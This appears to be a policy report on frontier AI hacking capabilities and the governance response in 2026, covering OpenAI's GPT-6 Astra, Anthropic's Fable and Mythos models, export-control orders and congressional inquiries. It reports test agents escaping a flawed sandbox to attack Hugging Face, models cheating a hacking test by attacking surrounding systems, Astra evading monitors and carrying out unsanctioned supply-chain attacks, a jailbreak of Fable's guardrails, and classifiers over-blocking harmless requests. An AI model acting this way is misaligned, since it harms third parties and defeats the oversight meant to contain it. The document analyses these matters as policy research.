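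OpenAI's evidence is that its classifiers flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe in tests it ran after the incident. Any competent cyber classifier should flag those answers, because ExploitGym asks models to write working attacks. If the classifiers had been blocking such answers during the original test, it could not have run normally and the agents would have had much less reason to visit Hugging Face, so in that sense the stronger claim may well be true. But the later tests do not show that the classifiers could distinguish an authorised exercise from an attack on a real company.

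OpenAI also tried "auto-review", an option in its coding product Codex in which a second model examines risky actions before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested. This is better evidence because it concerns the intrusion itself. But auto-review can prevent those actions only if it is switched on and someone refuses permission when the system asks for confirmation.

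Nearly all the agents ran on a research prototype that never had a production version. OpenAI trains activation classifiers separately for each model because internal signals differ between models, so it would have had to train new ones for the prototype. The other classifiers read text and could have worked on the prototype without retraining.

The claim is most convincing when applied to an ordinary customer who tries to run the same hacking test through an OpenAI product. It offers little reassurance about the next internal test, because developers will have to keep switching off blocking guardrails in such tests, though they can leave on monitors that only alert staff. A strong sandbox matters more in a test than in a product because it may be the only layer that restricts what the agents can do.

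### Restricted and tiered release

A developer that doubts its guardrails can limit who gets the model. Anthropic did this in spring 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

Test results gave good reason for caution. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, so these results did not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-run company.

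OpenAI preferred tiered access for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. It wanted access to be as broad as possible, subject to identity checks. This approach helps more defenders, including some that a developer choosing partners by hand would never have considered. But it also creates more accounts that criminals could steal or obtain with false papers. Tiers seem the better choice for a moderately capable model, though the case for a short list of partners gets stronger as the damage one bad user could do increases.

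Restricting one company's model also has a limited effect. Within about a month of the Mythos Preview result, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the simulation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the institute saw such skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, other developers will reach the same level without trying to build a hacking model.

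In July, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap held for Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. The institute cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, restricted release is best seen as a way to give defenders some months to find and repair flaws.

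### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it either by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had rated a model Critical for hacking.

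Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but this may overstate its ability because OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time on this version, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5 percent of the time. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

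The most persuasive tests used real software. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. It produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

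Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an outside view from the testing company involved in Anthropic's and Meta's incidents. On its hardest suite, which uses real software and hardware, Astra's success rate rose with that of its predecessor as the baseline:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

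Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to the system card. The "Critical" rating therefore rested mainly on OpenAI's own expert tests. Two well-protected products are also fewer than the "many" in the definition of "Critical". OpenAI was still right to apply the rating, because treating a dangerous model as safe would be a much worse mistake than the reverse.

The rating required safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra, isolated its test environments, monitored every use in which the model could operate tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Some of these measures overlapped with repairs after the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two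 weeks.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. A limited group of organisations in the Daybreak programme received it first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. For ordinary users, the system might pause a long task that had no obvious connection to hacking.

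OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, on the recommendation of an internal safety group. Both relied on a safeguards report, of which the public has only a summary. Withholding details that would help attackers is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether the safeguards were sufficient.

Two findings suggest caution. Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, which weakens a safeguard that depends partly on reading the model's reasoning. Monitors that also see the agent's actions do better.

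OpenAI examined Astra's own behaviour with a test modelled on the July intrusion. Agents were given very difficult hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model can do well on a test based on an incident its developer has just studied and still misbehave in a different setting. OpenAI had revised the system card on 9 September to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

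### The UK institute's December test

By the end of 2026 the institute needed a harder simulation. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so models had to find their own route. Its designers reviewed the network's security as they would a real company's, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

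The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect what the models do in public deployment. The test also favoured the models because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Twelve runs are a small sample, though 12 successes out of 12 would be unlikely if the true success rate in these conditions were below about 75 percent.

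The test shows how much the safety of releasing Astra depends on its guardrails. Jailbreaking a model that cannot break into a secured network does limited damage, but jailbreaking Astra might let an attacker break into one for the price of a hotel room. The failure rates in OpenAI's refusal tests therefore matter more for Astra than they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's are lower. Someone who stole Astra's weights would not need a jailbreak, because most of the guardrails are separate systems on OpenAI's servers.

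The result applies more directly to a developer's own tests, which often run with safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, never solved Zero Energy. Its successors solved it in every completed run, so a sandbox that would contain GPT-5.6 Sol may not contain them.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic chose this pause itself, whereas the government imposed the suspension of Anthropic's models covered in section 8.

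The pause goes further than OpenAI's approach to Astra, which was to delay release for a few weeks, strengthen the guardrails and accept more wrongful blocks. It avoids exposing the public to a powerful model behind a filter that Anthropic considers inadequate. But legitimate customers have to wait, including defenders who don't qualify for restricted access, and rivals can keep releasing models. The pause also doesn't affect models that Anthropic has already released.

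Anthropic could make the pause easier to judge by naming the results that would count as enough improvement to end it: a minimum share of harmful requests blocked, a maximum share of legitimate requests blocked, and a number of hours that skilled outside testers must spend without finding a universal jailbreak. Otherwise, commercial pressure could lower the standard as the wait gets longer, and customers would have no way to tell.

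## Government review of model releases

Anthropic's November pause was voluntary, but in June 2026 the federal government had forced two of its models out of use. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company shut both off for everyone. No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The department relied instead on export controls, the rules on what goods and technology American companies may send abroad.

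### The June suspension

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes controls; Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 14 June | More than 50 security leaders ask the government to lift the controls |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues |
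| 26 June | Listed organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong guardrails and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to selected partners for defensive security work.

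Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's guardrails. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

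The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models available.

It is doubtful that the jailbreak was serious enough to justify this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale that scores jailbreaks on four points:

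- how much ability they add beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack they unlock
- how little work it takes to turn them into an attack
- how easily someone could find them

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and a method that unlocks harmless work might lead to one that unlocks something worse. Alex Stamos, a security executive who opposed the order, said Anthropic and the third party that reported the problem disagreed about how serious it was.

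The government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's guardrails before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Unless CAISI reached that view of the original guardrails only after 12 June, it is hard to see why an immediate worldwide order was needed.

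Mythos returned first, although it had fewer guardrails, because the Commerce Department could name the organisations allowed to use it. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" in the talks. Fable remained unavailable for another four days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

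Anthropic also committed to give government officials earlier access to important models and their guardrails, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for their research. The German broadcaster DW cited a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to commitments by the company.

### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The legal website Just Security reports that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

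Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

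The regulation is an odd basis for an order that covered foreigners from every country, including allies. A more basic question is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology.

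The department's past advice also weakens its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought the bureau did not already have that power.

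The department's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed-export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. Distillation is also a risk with any capable model that foreigners can use, so it does not explain why a jailbreak made Fable a special case.

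Courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later. Such cases are also difficult because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. Challengers must instead argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

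The government did little internal checking of the order either. Kessler confirmed that it had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. An application to export a single item could therefore get more scrutiny than this order, which cut off two models worldwide.

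### Protest from security leaders

Defenders were the quickest to object. In a letter of 14 June, they argued that the order would make it harder to find and fix software flaws while attackers kept using other AI tools. They also argued that rival models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, had similar abilities, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, who signed the letter, thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs, but only an incremental advance on models that were already open.

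These two arguments conflict, because if other models were nearly as good, defenders could switch to them and lose little during an 18-day suspension. The protest is more convincing on procedure. Stamos said that regulation should rest on evidence, clear definitions and consistent application, and that the order met none of these standards. Earlier in the year, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply risk after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models. Without published criteria, outsiders could not check whether that dispute had influenced the June decision.

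### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to limit access to its new models. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, but offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had shown officials the models beforehand and was limiting access at their request. The national security concerns came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

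*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted customers' names to the government, which gave feedback on them. The company described the arrangement as voluntary but did not want it to become the long-term default. Such a request is hard to refuse two weeks after the government disabled a competitor's models. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime".

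The public release followed 13 days later. For customers, this was a milder form of control than Anthropic's, because nobody lost access to a model they were already using. But a company the government left off the list had no published criteria to consult and no way to appeal.

### How review works under Executive Order 14409

The administration already had a plan for voluntary review when it acted against Anthropic. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

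1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
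4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the period as coming before public release.

The order does not list what a developer must provide besides access to the model. Officials asked companies for versions as close as possible to the public one, according to Axios. That makes the results more relevant to customers but leaves little time to fix any problems reviewers find. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants may also face questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attacks by their own testers.

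Reviewers under the order measure hacking ability. The order's text does not require them to test guardrails or check whether a model tends to exceed its instructions, which was the problem in July. CAISI's testing is broader and covers biological and chemical risks. In May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers with testing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the order gives CAISI no role by name. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must design the process, and they are only required to consult the Commerce Department.

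A bad result has no automatic consequence. *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, by the digital policy project CADE, reports that the government gains no power to delay a release and that it is unclear what officials would do if a model proved especially dangerous. The order also states that it gives no authority for mandatory licensing. However, it leaves agencies' existing powers intact, so the department could write to Anthropic ten days later without breaching it. Kessler has since said that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. A developer that takes part therefore has no promise that a good result will protect it, and one that stays out risks an export order.

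The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that unclassified material does not need to be broadcast to everyone. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models, limits staff access to a model during review and requires detailed access logs. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, although both terms help determine which models it covers.

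Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the White House's framework for evaluating AI models "baffling", Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). There is good reason to classify the test itself, because developers could train models to do well on it and foreign governments could learn what the NSA looks for. That doesn't justify withholding the names of the officials who decide or how long they have to do so. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

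At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a further set of commitments on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called them "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they came with no enforcement mechanism.

### The nine requests of 3 August

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy. They criticised the administration for acting unpredictably in June and for risking inaction after the Hugging Face intrusion. Their nine requests make a good checklist for fair review, and neither the June suspension nor the executive order does well on it.

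| What the senators asked for | June suspension | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public standards for judging risk | None published | Classified test and threshold |
| 2. Legal authority for restrictions | Export controls, on a disputed reading | None, because review is voluntary |
| 3. Agencies and officials responsible | Commerce Department, without interagency review | NSA director decides which models are covered |
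| 4. A role for independent experts | None disclosed | Not mentioned |
| 5. Notice, evidence, deadlines and appeal | Immediate effect, verbal evidence | Up to 30 days' access; no appeal mentioned |
| 6. Criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions | General references to safeguards and "diversion risks" | Not mentioned |
| 7. Authority for changes that officials request informally, and records of them | Private negotiations | Not mentioned |
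| 8. Protection for legitimate users | Listed partners regained Mythos after two weeks | Early access for trusted partners |
| 9. Whether restrictions encourage use of Chinese models | No published assessment | Not mentioned |

The senators' sixth request would have made the most difference in June. They wanted the government to distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from abilities that create an unacceptable risk. Amazon had found a narrow problem, and Anthropic fixed it within about two weeks. Fable would probably have stayed available under a rule that gave developers a deadline to fix such problems and reserved suspension for universal jailbreaks or attacks already under way.

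The fifth request is harder to meet in an emergency, because a developer cannot have a full hearing before the government acts. Aviation law provides for a hearing soon afterwards. If the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's certificate in an emergency, the pilot can ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency existed. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. A similar rule would have given Anthropic a ruling on whether the order was urgent well before its 18 days of negotiation ended.

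Four House members, two from each party, had already asked the department about evidence and process in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked whether officials had requested that Anthropic voluntarily pause or repair the model before issuing the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control.

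The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, which set the deadline in early September. None of the offices they wrote to immediately responded to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*. About a week after the deadline, the administration had still not published the framework, though it may have replied to the senators privately.

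### Four bills

The senators also argued that rigorous and predictable review ultimately needs a statute. Four proposals would provide one, though none had become law by early December. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The other three are more recent, and the newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

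| Bill | Who decides | Evidence | Effect on release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Developers' information and federal testing | Developers must take part before deployment | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations | Government can block a dangerous model | Revised House proposal |
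| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations | Advanced models need approval | Senate proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies | Government can block a dangerous model and limit how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

According to Senator Blumenthal's office, the first bill would set up a programme to collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Its penalties start at $1 million a day. A developer complies by taking part, and the bill sets no test score that a model must reach, so a dangerous model could still go on sale unless Congress or another agency stepped in.

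The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, who signed the August letter, requires approval for a model's release, so a slow regulator would keep the model off the market. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the government has to act to block a model, so a slow regulator would more likely let it through. Trahan's bill also sets no binding federal safety standards. A company whose model the government blocked might therefore have little to measure the decision against, which was Anthropic's complaint in June.

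The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up its programme, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Neither figure limits how long the review of a particular model could take, which matters more to a developer with a product ready. Appeals would probably be easier than under export controls. Companies can ordinarily challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, and the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from such challenges would not cover a new regulator unless Congress repeated it. But a court case can take months, so developers would still need a quick appeal within the agency.

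All four are unlikely to pass soon. Trump opposes legislation, and in September Duball described Congress as at an impasse. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Would review have reached the Hugging Face models?

Most of these schemes examine a model before its release, but nearly all the agents in the July intrusion ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The voluntary framework would not have covered the prototype. A developer can ask about a model still under development, but the government's period of access is tied to a planned release.

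The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had just examined. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, the day agents took over the application they used as a base for the attack. Officials had been concerned with what customers might do with Sol, and had no reason to consider what it might do inside OpenAI's own hacking test, where the classifiers were switched off and the sandbox was flawed.

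Export controls could in principle have applied to the prototype, because the June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. But the government would first have needed to know the prototype existed, and American researchers could have kept running the same test.

The MONITOR Act's approval rule also depends on release, so it would not have applied. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has the same weakness, because developers submit information before deployment. Blumenthal nevertheless cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to pass it. The bill might have helped indirectly if the Energy Department had asked OpenAI about loss of control in general and learned of the message board from the answer. The FRONTIER Act's power to block dangerous models would have helped only if it covered models used internally and the regulator had heard about the prototype in time.

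The SAFE AI Act has the best chance of covering a similar case. Evaluators working inside OpenAI could have seen the prototype without waiting for a release date, and might have heard about the alert of 27 June. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that closely fits the intrusion. Its usefulness would still depend on whether evaluators could stop a test or only report their concerns.

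A coalition of 20 organisations wants Congress to address this gap. In a letter of 16 September, the coalition asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). This would cover the prototype, but a single examination might not be enough. OpenAI began training the prototype on 11 June, and agents were attacking Hugging Face a month later. A model changes throughout training, so reviewers who tested an early version could have missed the persistence that later caused the trouble.

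Rules for the test itself might have worked better. A regulator could require live monitoring, a sandbox with no route to the internet and a named person with authority to stop the test, whether or not the developer plans to sell the model. OpenAI adopted several of these measures after the intrusion. Government reviewers would need to follow the same rules, because they also run hacking tests on powerful models and those tests can go wrong, as the British institute's did with Mythos 5 (section 5).

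### Binding review and the Chinese alternative

The main argument for binding review is that developers can opt out of a voluntary scheme. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done. The developer with the weakest guardrails may have the strongest reason to avoid a review because it has the most to lose. Voluntary review also puts careful companies at a disadvantage if they wait 30 days while a competitor releases at once.

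In June, the government removed two models from the market without a licensing law. Developers therefore already face compulsory restrictions, but without published standards or a proper appeal. This weakens the usual objection that binding rules would burden an industry now free of them. While objecting to the order, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

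The first argument against government review is that it takes time from defenders. If Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks (section 7) and their developers keep to their own schedule, a 30-day delay takes up a seventh to a quarter of the period in which defenders have better tools. Early access for trusted partners reduces this loss for large infrastructure operators, but small security firms are less likely to get it.

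The senators added that unpredictable restrictions make Chinese models more attractive. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI company, which roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and reflect what investors expect rather than whether customers have switched.

Their other example, Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model during the July attack, is more complicated. The government had lifted its controls by then, and the guardrails on American models stopped the company's staff. But those guardrails may be connected to the earlier controls. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked more harmless requests, and Fable was among the models that refused Hugging Face about two weeks later. The new classifier may not have caused that refusal, since Fable's original guardrails were already broad and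 might have blocked the same work. Still, reviewers who count only successful jailbreaks will push developers towards blocking harmless requests.

Open-weight models limit what either kind of review can achieve. The White House framework excludes them, and an American statute could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one abroad. A binding scheme would therefore make most sense if it set a fixed deadline, gave vetted defenders access during the review, and automatically allowed release if the deadline passed without the government finding a specific danger.

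## Answering letters and investigations from Congress

Between 31 July and 10 September 2026, members of both parties sent OpenAI at least six requests for information about the Hugging Face intrusion. None was a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose how much to answer. In its reply to the longest list of questions, OpenAI mostly referred to material it had already published.

### What Congress can compel

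| Form of inquiry | Who can start it | Must the company comply? | If an answer is knowingly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's letter | Any member | No | Usually no federal crime |
| Request for a briefing | Any member or committee | No | A crime if the briefing is part of a committee's authorised inquiry |
| Committee investigation | Committee or subcommittee, usually through its chair | Not unless a subpoena follows | Up to five years in prison |
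| Subpoena for documents | Committee or subcommittee | Yes | Up to five years in prison |
| Sworn testimony | Committee or subcommittee | Only under subpoena | Up to five years in prison for perjury |

Each committee's rules determine whether its chair can issue a subpoena alone or needs either a vote or the agreement of the other party's senior member. The minority party normally cannot issue one by itself.

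An executive who defies a subpoena risks one to twelve months in jail for contempt. But the full House or Senate must first vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department can decline to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order compliance. It voted 96 to 0 to do so in 2016 against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website. The court ruled in August 2016, ten months after a subcommittee issued the subpoena. A frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so one issued in December 2026 would expire within weeks.

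Most inquiries therefore depend on a company's wish to avoid bad publicity, which is not always enough to make it cooperate. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley investigated Meta over its chatbots' conversations with children. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined an invitation to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025).

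State attorneys general can act more quickly than Congress. A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear with records about the July intrusion. The deadline was 14 September, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026), two weeks before OpenAI's answers to Hawley were due.

### False statements and obstruction

It is a federal crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to Congress. Apart from administrative matters, the law covers only statements made in an investigation or review under the authority of a committee, subcommittee or similar body. It probably does not cover replies to members writing on their own behalf, but a false answer to Hawley, who leads a subcommittee investigation, could lead to prosecution.

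The law also covers concealment, but courts generally treat silence as a crime only when there is a legal duty to disclose. A company is unlikely to break the law by openly declining to answer a question it isn't required to answer.

Perjury requires a false statement under oath. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it avoids the question. The questioner is responsible for noticing the evasion and asking again.

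Telling the literal truth is a weaker defence against a charge of obstruction. A separate law punishes anyone who "corruptly" obstructs a committee's inquiry, also with up to five years in prison. The law defines "corruptly" as acting with an improper purpose, including by making misleading statements or by withholding or destroying documents. A company should suspend its routine deletion of messages and logs as soon as a committee writes to it.

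### The requests to OpenAI

Some of the earliest contact was informal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the last week of July. Such a meeting lets a senator ask blunt questions, but it usually leaves no public record.

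On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026), has no numbered questions and no deadline. OpenAI could easily have met the request with a private presentation. The request in the committee's press release, House Homeland Security Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, is for a briefing "as soon as possible".

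On 10 August, Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui and 27 other House Democrats sent OpenAI a much more detailed letter. It contains 23 questions with a total of 33 lettered parts (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The members gave OpenAI two weeks to answer and asked it to publish its logs. Casar sent a similar letter to Anthropic.

On the same day, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath about the intrusions and the risk of mass unemployment (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They had to ask Johnson, a Republican, because the majority party controls the committees.

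OpenAI replied to Casar and Matsui on 31 August, a week late. It told them it was working towards fully automated shutdown procedures for severe problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), work it had already announced. It did not supply the logs. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient", listed nine matters it had left open and set a new deadline of 15 September. Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

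Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked seven questions and requested answers by 24 September. Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on behalf of the Senate subcommittee he chairs, which oversees disaster management. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that he asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents by 1 October. CyberScoop reported that the documents included internal communications.

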